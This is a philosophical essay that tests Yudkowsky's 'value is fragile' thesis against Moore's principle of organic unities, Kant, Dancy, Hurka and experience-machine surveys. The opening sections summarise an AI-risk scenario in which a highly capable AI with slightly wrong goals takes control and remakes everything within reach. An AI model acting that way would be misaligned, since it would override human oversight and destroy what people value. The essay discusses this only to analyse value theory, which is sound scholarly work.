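# Organic Unities and the Fragility of Objective Value

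## The claim that value is fragile, and the question for realists

An organic unity is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave the idea its best-known statement in 1903, and he took it to be a fact about goodness rather than about anyone's taste. The idea that value is fragile is much newer and comes from writing about artificial intelligence. On this view, a future could keep almost everything people care about, lack one thing, and be worth next to nothing. The two ideas seem to fit together, because if a whole can be worth more than its parts would be separately, then perhaps removing one part can lower the whole's value by far more than that part's own share, even if no one minds. Whether this follows is a question for value theory.

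### Intrinsic value, and what settles it

Philosophers call the value a thing has in itself, apart from what it causes, intrinsic value. When two old friends have dinner together, most people would say the evening has this kind of value, since it would be worth having even if nothing came of it. The bus ride that brought one of them there was good only for what it led to.

On the simplest account, the evening's value is the sum of the values of its parts. If the food is worth 2, the music 1 and the conversation 7, in some arbitrary unit, then the evening is worth 10, and without the music it is worth 9. On this additive picture, each part contributes the same amount to any whole it joins. The value of an organic unity, however, differs from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, the friends' talk and their fondness for each other might each be worth little apart and a great deal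 together.

What makes any of these figures correct is a separate matter. Realism about value is the view that some things are good independently of what anyone believes, feels or wants about them. Subjectivism about value is the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of some person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the contrast with a diamond. The diamond consists of carbon whatever people think, and everyone could be wrong about it. That it is worth $1000 depends on people, because the price would move if they all changed their minds. For a realist the goodness of the dinner is like the carbon; for a subjectivist it is like the price. (The encyclopedia's own word for the price-like view is "non-objectivism". It keeps "subjectivism" for the narrower thesis that people who make moral judgments are reporting their own attitudes.)

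Realists can grant that the dinner's value depends on minds in one respect, since the friends' pleasure is part of what makes the evening good, and pleasure is mental. They deny that the evening needs anyone's favourable attitude to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if every kind of dependence on minds counted, anti-realism would be trivially true, because the moral standing of an action nearly always has something to do with intentions, pleasures or pains. So a world could lose its value by losing its pleasures, and the loss would still be objective. If realism is true, everyone in some future could also be delighted with it and still be mistaken about how good it is.

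### Yudkowsky's thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. In a blog post, *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it are inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morals and from the "metamorals" by which people revise them. He wrote that he would be glad of a galaxy of strange beings who pursue pleasures he could not empathise with and objectives he could not understand. But he expected that a future without this inheritance would be dull.

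His best-known example concerns boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with nearly all of human morality except this desire might find a single superb experience and replay it until the end of time, as far out into space as it could reach. Nothing in this future is described as painful, but Yudkowsky judged it to be worth nothing, or close to it. His related post *In Praise of Boredom* distinguishes harmless repetition, such as obeying the same laws of physics every day, from the harmful kind, such as playing one level of a video game for ever, even with slightly different pixel colours each time. The mind's missing desire therefore leaves the world it makes without real novelty.

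Another imagined mind has every human value except the valuing of conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but it is not conscious and there is nobody else to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not quite know whether this was possible, but he thought a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". He also described the converse, a mind that constantly feels as if it were making discoveries, finding love and helping friends, but never does any of these things. He added that the future would have been good if that mind had pursued both the feelings and their real objects. The pair is more interesting for value theory than either case alone because, on his judgments, discovery and feeling are each worth almost nothing without the other but worth a great deal together.

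Yudkowsky did not think every loss would be like this. "Not every single blow will shatter all value," he wrote, though more than one possible blow would. MIRI's later summary, *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), argues that getting a goal system 90 per cent right does not secure 90 per cent of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's telephone number correctly does not reach somebody 90 per cent similar to him. Readers tend to remember this comparison, which makes his qualification easy to miss. Taken literally, it overstates his thesis, because every digit of a telephone number is indispensable and he claimed only that several dimensions of value are.

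The examples are about minds because he was thinking of a future in which a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals has gained control and remakes everything within its reach. This scenario draws on two other theses that MIRI lists alongside the fragility thesis. One is that an AI able to improve itself could become enormously powerful, and the other is that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible.

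In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) draws from Yudkowsky's work the broader lesson that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong goal tends to end in valueless or horrible places. His version of value fragility concerns two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after each has thought them through. B should expect a future that A has optimised very hard to be poor by B's standards, and A should expect the same of a future optimised by B. The agents need not be machines. Carlsmith mentions friends who would accept endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of pleasant illusion, and whose ethics would therefore shatter all value by Yudkowsky's standards. The two-agent version concerns only value according to somebody. A realist also wants to know whether the future that A makes is poor regardless of what A and B think of it.

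### Two claims in one thesis

The thesis that value is fragile conflates two claims. One is that a good state can lose nearly all its value when it loses one ingredient. The other is that an agent optimising for a slightly wrong goal will bring about a state missing such an ingredient.

The claim that a future missing one ingredient of value would be worthless does not imply that a small error in an agent's values would be disastrous, nor does the second claim imply the first. Suppose that a future without novelty is worthless. An agent that cared about novelty a little less than it should might still produce plenty of it, so its small error would do little damage. Conversely, a universe full of paperclips may well be worthless, but it lacks novelty, consciousness, friendship and everything else of value at once, so it is no evidence about what happens when only one of them is missing.

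In *but exactly how complex and fragile*, the AI researcher Katja Grace observes that the case for fragility seems to rest on a few examples in which the written goals omit something entirely, and on the assumption that one AI quickly takes over and keeps its values forever. She thinks that goals a system learned from data, and learned somewhat wrongly, might destroy much less value. This is a good objection to the claim about agents, but it doesn't affect the claim about states, which is about omitting something entirely. MIRI's version of the boredom example is hard to classify as either omission or error, because its aliens have boredom, but with the setting "much lower", and still devote most of their computing power to one repeated experience. Yudkowsky has also made a more general claim, which Carlsmith quotes, that if one starts from an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and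 mutates it, the value of what the resulting AI produces "falls off rapidly". This claim covers small errors of every kind, and the examples of total omission do not establish it.

Most of the argument in *Value is Fragile* also supports the claim about agents. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful mind would not automatically acquire boredom, because the human craving for novelty is an accident of evolution, and most goal-directed minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then exploit the best option they had found. He gives no comparable argument that the resulting future would be worthless, but describes it and expects the reader to agree. He therefore bases the claim about states on judgments about cases, and assessing whether those judgments could be right requires a theory of how parts and wholes have value. How a state came about does not matter to that theory, so AI can be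 set aside.

Three terms make the claim about states precise. Collapse is the loss of all or nearly all of a whole's value when one ingredient is removed. An ingredient is essential if a good whole collapses without it, and enhancing if removing it lowers the whole's value but leaves much of it. The music at the dinner is presumably enhancing, while the presence of the actual friend, rather than an actor who plays him perfectly, might be essential. An ingredient can be enhancing in one whole and essential in another, as music is at a dinner and at a concert. An ingredient whose removal takes away 70 per cent of the value would fit neither label comfortably.

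The claim that a future without novelty would lose "nearly all" of its value requires a scale with a zero. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay on how hard it would be for humanity to reach a future close to the best it could achieve, defines amounts of value by gambles, with early extinction as the zero. A near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if and only if a 50–50 chance of the near-best future or early extinction is better than having the other for certain. By extension, a future without novelty has lost 99 per cent of its value if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 1 per cent chance of the same future with novelty and a 99 per cent chance of extinction. On this definition the claim about boredom is a strong one, and someone who finds the repeated experience merely disappointing may not be willing to take the gamble.

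Moorhouse and MacAskill think a single flaw could make a future miss out on almost all value. In one of their examples, which is close to Yudkowsky's, this could happen to a future of almost identical lives, each optimised for wellbeing, if diversity matters morally. But they measure a future against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, and they accept that one which falls far short might still be wonderful in absolute terms. To test for collapse, we instead compare a whole with the same whole minus one ingredient, and ask whether what remains is worth much.

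### The argument to be tested

People often take the fragility thesis to rest on subjectivism, because Yudkowsky wrote that any criterion for improving on human morals would exist in "our brains, and our brains alone", and Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* contrasts this outlook with that of realists who think a sufficiently intelligent mind could discover the good by reasoning. On this reading, value is easy to lose because it depends on human attitudes, so a realist could set the worry aside.

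Moore's view suggests that the realist may not get off so lightly. The argument runs as follows.

1. Some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes.
2. Valuable wholes are organic unities.
3. Therefore objective value is fragile: a good whole can lose nearly all its value when it loses one ingredient.

Organic unities become relevant because the plain additive picture of value has room for one essential ingredient but has trouble with two. A single part might carry 98 of a whole's 100 units. But suppose that losing novelty would remove more than 90 per cent of a future's value, and that losing conscious experience would too. If the total is a sum of separate parts and none of them is bad, novelty and experience must each supply more than nine tenths of it, which is impossible. Adding a large evil would restore the sum (100 + 100 − 100 = 100, and taking away either good leaves nothing),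 but Yudkowsky's examples contain no such evil. More careful additive views instead divide the future into different parts before adding. Without such a division, anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's claim that at least two different losses would each destroy nearly all of a future's value has to give up the plain additive picture.

That shows only that fragility of his kind requires something like organic unities. The argument requires the converse, that organic unities make value fragile, which does not follow. A dinner worth 10 whose two halves would be worth 4 and 5 on their own is an organic unity, since the halves add up to 9, but losing either half still leaves 40 or 50 per cent of the original value. A dinner worth 10 whose halves would be worth 0.1 each is also an organic unity, and losing either half removes 99 per cent of its value. Premise 2 is true of both dinners, although only the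 second is fragile.

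## Moore's view that a whole has value beyond its parts

Both dinners count as organic unities under Moore's definition in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), so we can't tell from the definition alone whether he thought good things were fragile. There is better evidence in the book's last chapter, where he worked out what each ingredient contributed to some of the best things he knew of.

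### The principle of organic unities

Moore thought it certain that two good things can form a whole immensely better than the sum of the two, and that a good thing and an indifferent one can form a whole immensely better than the good thing by itself. He was also certain that two bad things, or a bad thing and an indifferent one, can form a whole much worse than the sum of their badness. It seemed to him that indifferent things alone could make up a whole of great positive or negative value. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that adding something bad could improve a good whole or turn a bad one into a good one.

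Good wholes whose parts are neither good nor bad seem the most fragile. If such a whole has only two parts, removing either leaves something with no value. If it has three or more, the remaining parts may still form a valuable whole.

Moore's first example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought this state had great intrinsic value, whereas the same object with nobody conscious of it has comparatively little, and most people would say none. The value of consciousness by itself does not explain the difference. Consciousness is part of every state in which someone is aware of something, and some of those states, such as staring at a blank wall, are worth very little even though their object is neutral and so can't lower their value. Adding the value of the consciousness to the value of the object therefore does not give the value of the two together.

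This argument assumes that consciousness has the same value whether its object is a sunset or a wall. Someone could instead say that consciousness becomes more valuable when its object is beautiful. The whole state would still have more value than the object and the consciousness would have separately, so it would still be an organic unity, but the extra value would lie in one of its parts, the consciousness.

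The word "organic" can mislead, because Moore does not use it to imply any causal connection between the parts of a whole. He took it from philosophers influenced by Hegel, who often used it for things whose parts depend on one another for their existence, as the organs of a body do. The patches of paint in a picture do not keep each other in existence, yet each may be indispensable to the picture's value. An organic unity in Moore's sense is therefore not fragile in the way a body is, because losing one part may leave the others unchanged, whereas one failing organ causes the others to fail.

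### Parts and means

Moore distinguished the parts of a good whole from the means that are usually also needed to bring it about. The bus ride that brought one of the friends to dinner was necessary only because of the laws of nature. Under other laws, he might have arrived without travelling, and the same evening, with the same value, could have followed. But the conversation is part of the evening itself, so no change in the laws of nature could produce the same evening without it.

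A part may be necessary to a valuable whole yet have no more intrinsic value than a bus ride. Moore compared inferring that a necessary part must itself be valuable to inferring, from the fact that there are two stones, that each stone is two. He thought that when people say a living arm has great value as part of a body but none apart from it, they are confusedly saying that the body has the value and the arm doesn't.

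This kind of necessity is also common, because every part of a whole is necessary to that exact whole, even the olives in the salad. If we remove a part, what remains is no longer the thing we called good, but it may be good too. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore called it "utterly untrue" that a thing can keep its value while losing some of its qualities. His reason was that the changed thing is a different thing, but he added that it may be as valuable as the original, or more so. We therefore have to judge the remainder afresh under the principle of organic unities.

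### Why a part keeps its value, and the formula

Moore insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. He set out the reason fully only later, in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), although it already shaped *Principia Ethica*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) points out. In the later paper he defined a kind of value as intrinsic if the question whether a thing has it, and how much, depends solely on the thing's own nature. He drew out two consequences. One and the same thing cannot have more of this value at one time, or in one set of circumstances, than in another. And anything exactly like it must have exactly as much, even in a universe with different causal laws. Colour behaves in the same way, he thought, since any patch exactly like this yellow one would have to be yellow too, wherever it existed.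 (He admitted that he did not know what sort of "must" this was, because he could not see how to derive it from any law of logic.)

A thing's nature, in this sense, does not depend on its relations to other things. Two patches of colour may be exactly alike even if only one has a red ring round it. Becoming part of a whole likewise changes only a thing's relations. The music at the dinner would be the same music if it played in an empty room. If its intrinsic value depends solely on its own nature, it has the same intrinsic value in both places.

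Suppose the evening is worth more than its parts would be separately. The parts have not changed in value, so the extra value must belong to the evening as a whole. This does not break Moore's rule, because the relations between the parts are external to each part but internal to the whole they form.

The encyclopedia puts the result as a formula. Let x have value *a* on its own and y have value *b*, and let them form a whole by standing in some relation to each other. Moore called the additional value of the combination its value "as a whole". If this is *c*, then the total, which he called its value "on the whole", is

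*a* + *b* + *c*.

The extra value *c* can be negative, and where it is zero there is no organic unity. It is 1 for the sturdier of the two dinners and 9.8 for the fragile one. Since the relation needs both x and y, removing y removes both *b* and *c* and leaves only *a*. Two ingredients can therefore both be essential on Moore's view, which was hard to explain on the plain additive picture. When *c* makes up most of the total, losing either part destroys most of the value.

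Other philosophers had accepted the principle before Moore without wanting a formula. Idealists such as F. H. Bradley held that the values of the parts dissolve in the whole, so nobody can calculate the whole's value from them. Moore still treats the whole's value as a sum that includes the values of the parts. But he could write it in this form only because of his strict idea of intrinsic value. A. C. Ewing, among others, thought that a thing's intrinsic value could depend on some of its relations. On that view, one might say that x itself comes to be worth *a* + *c* when it joins y. The total would be the same, but the difference affects how one describes cases like deserved punishment.

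### Isolation, and the reply to Sidgwick

Moore used a method of isolation to find the value of the parts. We imagine that a thing is all that exists and ask how good its existence would be. In *The Ideal*, he said that this guards against two errors. The first is mistaking a means for something good in itself. That mistake is hard to make about a bus ride, for example, once we imagine that nothing else exists. The second is assuming that if one part of a whole has no value, all the value must lie in the other parts.

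For a whole with two parts, isolating one is the same as removing the other, so Moore's judgments about isolated parts are also judgments about what remains when a part is removed. These judgments are sometimes hard to make, because Moore relied on a number of cases like an emotion without an object, which is hard to imagine at all.

Moore thought that Henry Sidgwick, the best-known hedonist of the generation before him, had made the error about remaining parts. Sidgwick argued that a world without consciousness, or more specifically without pleasure, would have no value. He held that things like knowledge and the contemplation of beauty do not seem desirable when we set aside the pleasant consciousness that goes with them, and he concluded that only pleasure is ultimately good.

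Replying to Sidgwick in *Hedonism*, Moore grants for the sake of argument that contemplating beauty without enjoying it is worthless. This shows only that contemplation is not enough. Pleasure may also be worthless by itself, and all the value may belong to the enjoyment of beauty, of which both are necessary parts. Sidgwick had isolated the contemplation but neglected to isolate the pleasure. Moore did so by imagining a universe containing only consciousness of pleasure, without even consciousness of being conscious. He thought nobody could suppose such a universe very desirable, however great the quantity of pleasure.

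Moore's objection that Sidgwick's conclusion doesn't follow is stronger than his claim that pleasure by itself is worth little. The objection is a point of logic, and I see no way around it for a hedonist who relies on that argument alone. The claim about pleasure is a judgment about a strange case, and a hedonist who finds a universe of pure pleasure splendid will not share it. Sidgwick also argued for hedonism on the ground that common sense praises things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. Moore doubted this and observed that even a perfect match would show only that pleasure is a reliable sign of value, since pleasure might regularly accompany other goods.

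The same point applies to Yudkowsky's example of a mind that makes genuine discoveries but is not conscious. If a universe containing only such a mind is worthless, then consciousness is essential to the value of discovery. But the loss of all value when consciousness is removed doesn't show that consciousness is the only good thing, or that a universe full of consciousness but without discoveries would be worth much.

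### Appreciation, one ingredient at a time

Moore believed that the most valuable things by far are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects, and he regarded them all as highly complex organic unities. His discussion of beauty in *The Ideal* is the closest the book comes to a test for collapse. For example, a woman might look at a fine landscape, see what is beautiful in it, be moved by it, and correctly believe that the landscape is there.

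Suppose first that she sees the beautiful qualities and knows that they are beautiful, but feels nothing. Moore initially claimed only that such a state cannot have any very high value. In his summary a few pages later, he made the stronger claim that cognition of beautiful things has little or no value without an appropriate emotion. Only the stronger claim amounts to collapse, and he didn't argue for the change.

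Moore also asked what we would think of someone who had the feeling that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony properly excites but was unaware of its beautiful qualities, because she was conscious of neither the notes nor the relations between them. He expected us to say that the feeling without this awareness was worth little. Hearing the notes would not be enough either, because a listener who failed to notice how they combine into melodies and harmonies would miss even the smallest beautiful elements of the symphony.

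Replacing part of a whole with the wrong thing can be worse than leaving that part out. The emotion that suits a beautiful object may have no value alone, but feeling it towards an ugly one is in most cases a considerable evil. Moore called this an error of taste. He distinguished it from an error of judgment, in which a person admires qualities that really are beautiful but wrongly believes that the object in front of her has them. An error of judgment leaves a good deal of value, while an error of taste leaves only whatever value the emotion has by itself.

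If the woman merely imagines the landscape, or sees it in a painting, without believing or disbelieving that it exists, Moore thought her state was still a great good, and equally good whether or not such a landscape existed somewhere. He thought that adding a true belief makes the state much better, and that adding a false one makes it worse than imagination alone but still worth having for its own sake. An example of the state with a false belief would be loving someone for admirable qualities the person lacks. Moore suggested that the religious believer's state might be another, if there is no God.

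| What the state contains | Moore's judgment of its value |
|---|---|
| Only the emotion, only the cognition, or only a true belief | Little or none |
| True belief with the emotion or with the cognition, but not both | Not very great |
| Emotion and cognition, without belief | A great good |
| Emotion and cognition, with true belief | Much better still |
| Emotion and cognition, with false belief | Worse than without belief, but worth having for its own sake |
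| Admiration of ugly qualities | Usually a considerable evil |

In Moore's analysis, therefore, emotion and cognition are essential ingredients, since the woman's experience loses nearly all its value without either, while true belief is an enhancing one. Moore himself called knowledge "absolutely essential" to the highest goods, but he meant that a state without knowledge cannot be among the very best, though it can still be very good.

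Unlike the other two ingredients, true belief is also something whose absence other things can make up for. Moore held that appreciating a real object may be as good as appreciating a far more beautiful imaginary one, or better. He used this to explain why loving nature and actual people can be as valuable as enjoying art, and why love for a human being might be better than love for God if God does not exist, although God would be the more perfect object. He did not suggest that anything could similarly make up for missing emotion or cognition, and it would be odd to say that a more spectacular view compensates someone for feeling nothing.

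The exchange also gives a rough idea of how much truth contributes. If truth multiplied the value of a state by a hundred, hardly any imagined landscape could be beautiful enough to match a real one. Moore wrote as if the two were about equal in value when the imagined object was much more beautiful. That suggests truth contributes a lot, but nowhere near 99 per cent of the total value.

Moore added that most beautiful objects are themselves organic unities. Contemplating one part of a painting may have no value by itself, yet contemplating the painting loses value if it leaves that part out. He did not say that it loses all its value. A part with no value of its own can thus add to a whole that keeps some value without it, as we should expect when a whole has many parts.

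Personal affection needs the same three ingredients and a further one, because its object should be good as well as beautiful. We love largely a person's mind, which Moore thought consists to a great extent of that person's own appreciation of beauty and of other people. Looks, words and gestures heighten the value of affection, so they seem to be enhancing. The fit between feelings and their objects matters much more. Moore said that a state containing these emotions may lose all its value, and become a great evil, if the accompanying thoughts are inappropriate.

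### The perfect illusion

To show that false beliefs have more wrong with them than their usual bad effects, Moore imagined an illusion more complete and permanent than any in this world. A single person spends eternity contemplating the most beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of the most admirable people imaginable, but none of it is real. His mistake never leads to disappointment, and he never discovers it. Moore judged that a universe consisting solely of this person would be "greatly inferior" to one in which the scenery and the people existed just as he believes them to.

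Part of the illusory universe's inferiority is easy to explain without organic unities, because it has only one inhabitant, while the real universe contains admirable people whose lives are good. Moore claimed that the illusion would be worse even apart from this, merely because the belief was false. To support this claim, he described someone who imagines the scenery and the people without believing in them, although they do exist. This case includes all the value of their existence, yet Moore thought it much worse than one in which the person also believes in them.

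That comparison shows that belief adds something when the objects are real, but belief might add just as much when they are not, in which case the illusion would lack only the objects. To rule this out, Moore needs his separate judgment that a state containing a false belief is worse than mere imagination. He had already made that judgment, so his position is consistent, but the argument depends on it more than he suggests.

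Moore also considered a subtler case, in which a person loves someone who exists, but the qualities she has in mind are exactly like his rather than the very same ones. This resembles the dinner at which an actor plays the absent friend perfectly. Moore judged the situation mildly, calling it "not so satisfactory" as one in which the person loved is the person who exists. So on his view, the actual friend's presence would probably be enhancing.

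Yudkowsky thought that a future in which a mind only feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends would be worth almost nothing. That mind resembles the person in Moore's perfect illusion. Moore thought that a great good remains even when the belief is false, so he would presumably have valued the illusion well above zero. Both judgments are compatible with the principle of organic unities, so we can't use it to choose between them.

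The disagreement may come partly from different views about which things are good. A person looking at an illusory landscape still sees its beautiful qualities, and so has both the cognition and the emotion that Moore considered essential. Much less remains of an illusory discovery, because nobody has discovered anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Moore never saw any intrinsic value in achievement, and the goods on his list are states of contemplation. A realist who values discovery and helping people as well as contemplation has more reason to think that an illusion would destroy nearly all value.

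### Experiments with experience machines

Philosophers now mostly discuss such illusions through Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people whatever experiences they liked, but once inside, they wouldn't know that none of it was real. He took our reluctance to plug in as a sign that we value reality as well as experience. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented Nozick's story to 79 first-year university students, and 66 of them (about 84 per cent) preferred reality.

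Readers who refuse Nozick's machine may also be showing status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. They assume that they already live in reality, so they might refuse the machine because it would be a change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education tells it, a man comes to your door and explains that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

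According to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, De Brigard gave groups of 24 students different descriptions of the life that awaited them outside the experience machine. One group was told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, another that they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and another received no description. Only 3 of the 24 students in the prison group chose reality. In a further version, students were warned that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent preferred to stay in the machine.

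The prison result is weak evidence against Moore. Someone who would rather keep a pleasant illusion than wake up in a cell may still think that truth is valuable, just not valuable enough to go to prison for. The 59 per cent is stronger evidence, although Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine would also mean losing all the relationships people had known. In his own survey, which covered two countries and included non-students, 71 per cent preferred the machine when the story stressed that leaving meant starting life afresh. He also tried a version in which reality came with copies of the same people and circumstances. This removes the loss involved in leaving, but people then give up nothing by choosing reality, so they may choose it without valuing it much.

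In his 2013 study, Weijers tried to remove the sources of bias one at a time. He gave seven versions of the story to two philosophy classes and two marketing classes, and each student answered only one. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story lowered the preference for reality by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the student should do, lowered it by another 12 points, and making neither option the status quo lowered it by 12 more. After all three changes, about 44 per cent still favoured reality. Weijers concluded that the revised story gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes. On his figures, status quo bias matters, but the step that addressed it directly accounts for less than a third of the 40-point fall.

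Status quo bias undermines one argument for Moore's view, that reality must have great value because so many people refuse Nozick's machine. It does less damage to Moore's own comparison. He asked which of two universes was better, so nobody has to give up their current life. His readers presumably believe they live in the real kind of universe, though, and could still be partial to it. The experiences in Moore's two universes are also equally good, whereas Nozick's machine offers better experiences than ordinary life does. A person could therefore accept Nozick's offer and still agree with Moore that the same experiences would have been worth far more if they were real.

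Later surveys have found people more willing to plug in. Weijers recruited 140 Americans online and described a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable and varied experiences, free of the health problems of ordinary life, with no real people inside. He asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, so contact was impossible either way, and 68 per cent said they should accept.

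The proportion of people who preferred reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent when existing relationships were lost. Weijers commented that losing them makes reality about half as valuable, but his figures measure how many people preferred reality, not how much they valued it. The result still fits Moore's analysis quite well. The real world is better than the illusion partly because of the people in it, and it loses some of its advantage when one can no longer reach them. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that an illusory life is worth almost nothing, since many respondents thought it the best choice open to them.

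In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk, and he points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there. The point about risk is fair, since a sceptical reader may not believe that the machine will work as promised. Second Life is weaker evidence, because its users meet other real people in it, while the person in Moore's illusion meets nobody.

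None of these surveys could detect collapse, however carefully it dealt with bias, because someone who thinks the illusion is worth 60 per cent of the real life will refuse it just as readily as someone who thinks it is worth 1 per cent. To tell them apart, a survey would have to offer a choice between the illusion for certain and a gamble on either the real life or no life at all, as Moorhouse and MacAskill do with whole futures. The first person should decline the gamble if the chance of the real life is 50 per cent, while the second should accept it even if the chance is 2 per cent.

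## The view that a part's value changes with its surroundings

Moore thought that parts keep their value, so he had to use the value of the whole to explain why real company is better than a perfect illusion of it. It seems at least as natural to say that enjoying someone's company is itself worth less when nobody is there. Philosophers call both answers value holism, because on neither can we find the value of a whole by adding up values that its parts have independently. On the answer Moore rejected, the conditional account, parts gain, lose or even reverse their value depending on what surrounds them, so wholes need no extra value of their own.

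### Kant's one unconditional good

The best-known example predates Moore's book by more than a century. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant claimed that nothing is good without qualification except a good will, which is roughly the commitment to do one's duty because it is one's duty. Intelligence, courage, riches and health are good in many respects, but they can become extremely bad in someone whose will is not good. A villain's coolness makes him more dangerous, and it also "directly makes him more abominable in our eyes". Kant made a similar claim about happiness: he thought an impartial spectator could never take pleasure in the unbroken prosperity of a being with no feature of a good will. The good will itself depends on no such condition, and Kant wrote that it would still shine "like a jewel" even if bad luck kept it from achieving anything.

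Happiness therefore has conditional value, meaning that it is valuable only when some further condition holds. The Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers often confuse the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between things that are good in themselves and things whose goodness depends on something else. We can want happiness for its own sake, and not merely as a means, even though its goodness depends on our character. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts both distinctions but thinks that Korsgaard's list of ways to value things is too short. For example, a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than as an end or for what it does.

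### Switching value on and turning it up

Jonathan Dancy defended a much more general version of the conditional account in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Dancy is a particularist, someone who thinks moral judgment does not need universal principles. He complained that philosophers weigh reasons as if on a kitchen scale, where "a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever it is combined with" (quoted in *A holist balance scale*). He thought one feature could alter the weight of another. He held a similar view of value, on which the same thing may be good in one setting and worthless or bad in another.

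Dancy also distinguished the features that give us a reason from those that merely enable them to do so, and from those that strengthen or weaken the reason. Suppose you promised to help a friend move house. The promise is a reason to help. It would give you no reason if your friend had got it out of you by threats, but the absence of threats is not itself a reason to help. If nobody else has turned up, your reason is stronger.

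Some conditions determine whether a thing has any value, while others affect only how much it has. For Kant, happiness has no value without a good will. The length of a friendship might affect only the amount of value. A conversation between two old friends might be worth 7, and the same conversation between new acquaintances 4.

A switch is not always an essential ingredient of the whole it belongs to. Suppose someone at the dinner gives a speech in honour of a guest, and the speech has value only if she is there to hear it. If she has already gone home, the speech is worth nothing, but the food and the conversation are as good as before. A feature that only increases value, rather than switching it on, can be essential. If friendship made a conversation fifty times as valuable, only 2 per cent of the value would remain without it. Whether the whole's value collapses without a feature depends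 on how much of that value the feature affects, and how strongly.

### Malicious pleasure

Suppose a man sees his rival fall and break a leg, and enjoys the sight. If the pain is worth −10 and the pleasure 4, simple addition gives −6, so the man's enjoyment has improved matters. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, points out that this looks wrong, because the combination seems at least as bad as the suffering alone. Moore could reply that the pleasure is still worth 4 but that taking pleasure in suffering has a value as a whole of, say, −9, which brings the total to −15. On the conditional account, the pleasure itself is bad when its object is someone's pain. If it is worth −5, the total is again −15. (Someone who wants to keep simple addition can instead deny that pleasure has any value until we specify what it is pleasure in.)

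The conditional account seems more natural here. Moore has to hold that the man's gloating contained something good, although something worse came with it. Most people would not regard his enjoyment as a good part of what happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* accepts that the conditional account may be closer to how such cases strike us, but it asks, following the philosopher Campbell Brown, why the pleasure becomes bad rather than the pain becoming worse because someone enjoyed it. A pain worth −19 and a pleasure worth 4 would also add up to −15. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he assigns the extra badness to the combination. A defender of the conditional account does, and can reasonably answer that the man's pleasure is about the pain, while the pain is not about his pleasure. The rival may never learn that anyone was watching, and his leg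 hurts just as much either way.

### Deserved punishment

Moore thought that wickedness and suffering are both bad, but that punishing a wicked person can make the situation better than leaving him unpunished. Suppose the wickedness has a value of −10, the suffering −6, and the fit between them 8. The total is then −8, which is 2 better than the wickedness alone. If we change the value of the suffering instead of counting the fit separately, we have to raise that value from −6 to 2 to reach the same total.

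As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this view seems to recommend the wrong response. If deserved suffering were simply good, it would make sense to be simply glad of it. A better response combines satisfaction that the punishment is just with sorrow at the pain. Moore can explain the sorrow, because on his account the pain is no less bad when it is deserved.

Changing the value of the wickedness instead would not help. The value would have to rise from −10 to −2, and imprisoning a murderer doesn't make the murder a much smaller evil.

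The objection has less force for people who doubt that suffering can ever improve matters. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, observes that we judge a punishment differently when we discover that the person was innocent. Someone who rejects retribution can agree, and might put the pain at −6 if the person is guilty and −12 if he is innocent. The pain then changes in value but is bad in both cases, so there is always something to regret. The case of punishment favours Moore only if deserved suffering makes the world better than no punishment would.

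### Why the two accounts agree on what is lost

In both cases, either account can give the same total, and Thomas Hurka (1998) showed in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* that this is always possible. On Moore's formula, a whole made of x and y is worth *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is the extra value of the combination. On the conditional account, we can add *c* to the value of one of the parts, so that inside the whole x is worth *a* + *c* and y is worth *b*. Hurka concluded that neither account is better at determining overall value, although each expresses some evaluative views more suitably than the other.

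The accounts then also agree on how much value is lost when a part is removed. If we remove y, only *a* remains on Moore's account. On the conditional account, *b* goes with y, and x falls from *a* + *c* to *a* because it loses the surroundings that raised its value. The loss is *b* + *c* in both cases, which is (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*) of the original value.

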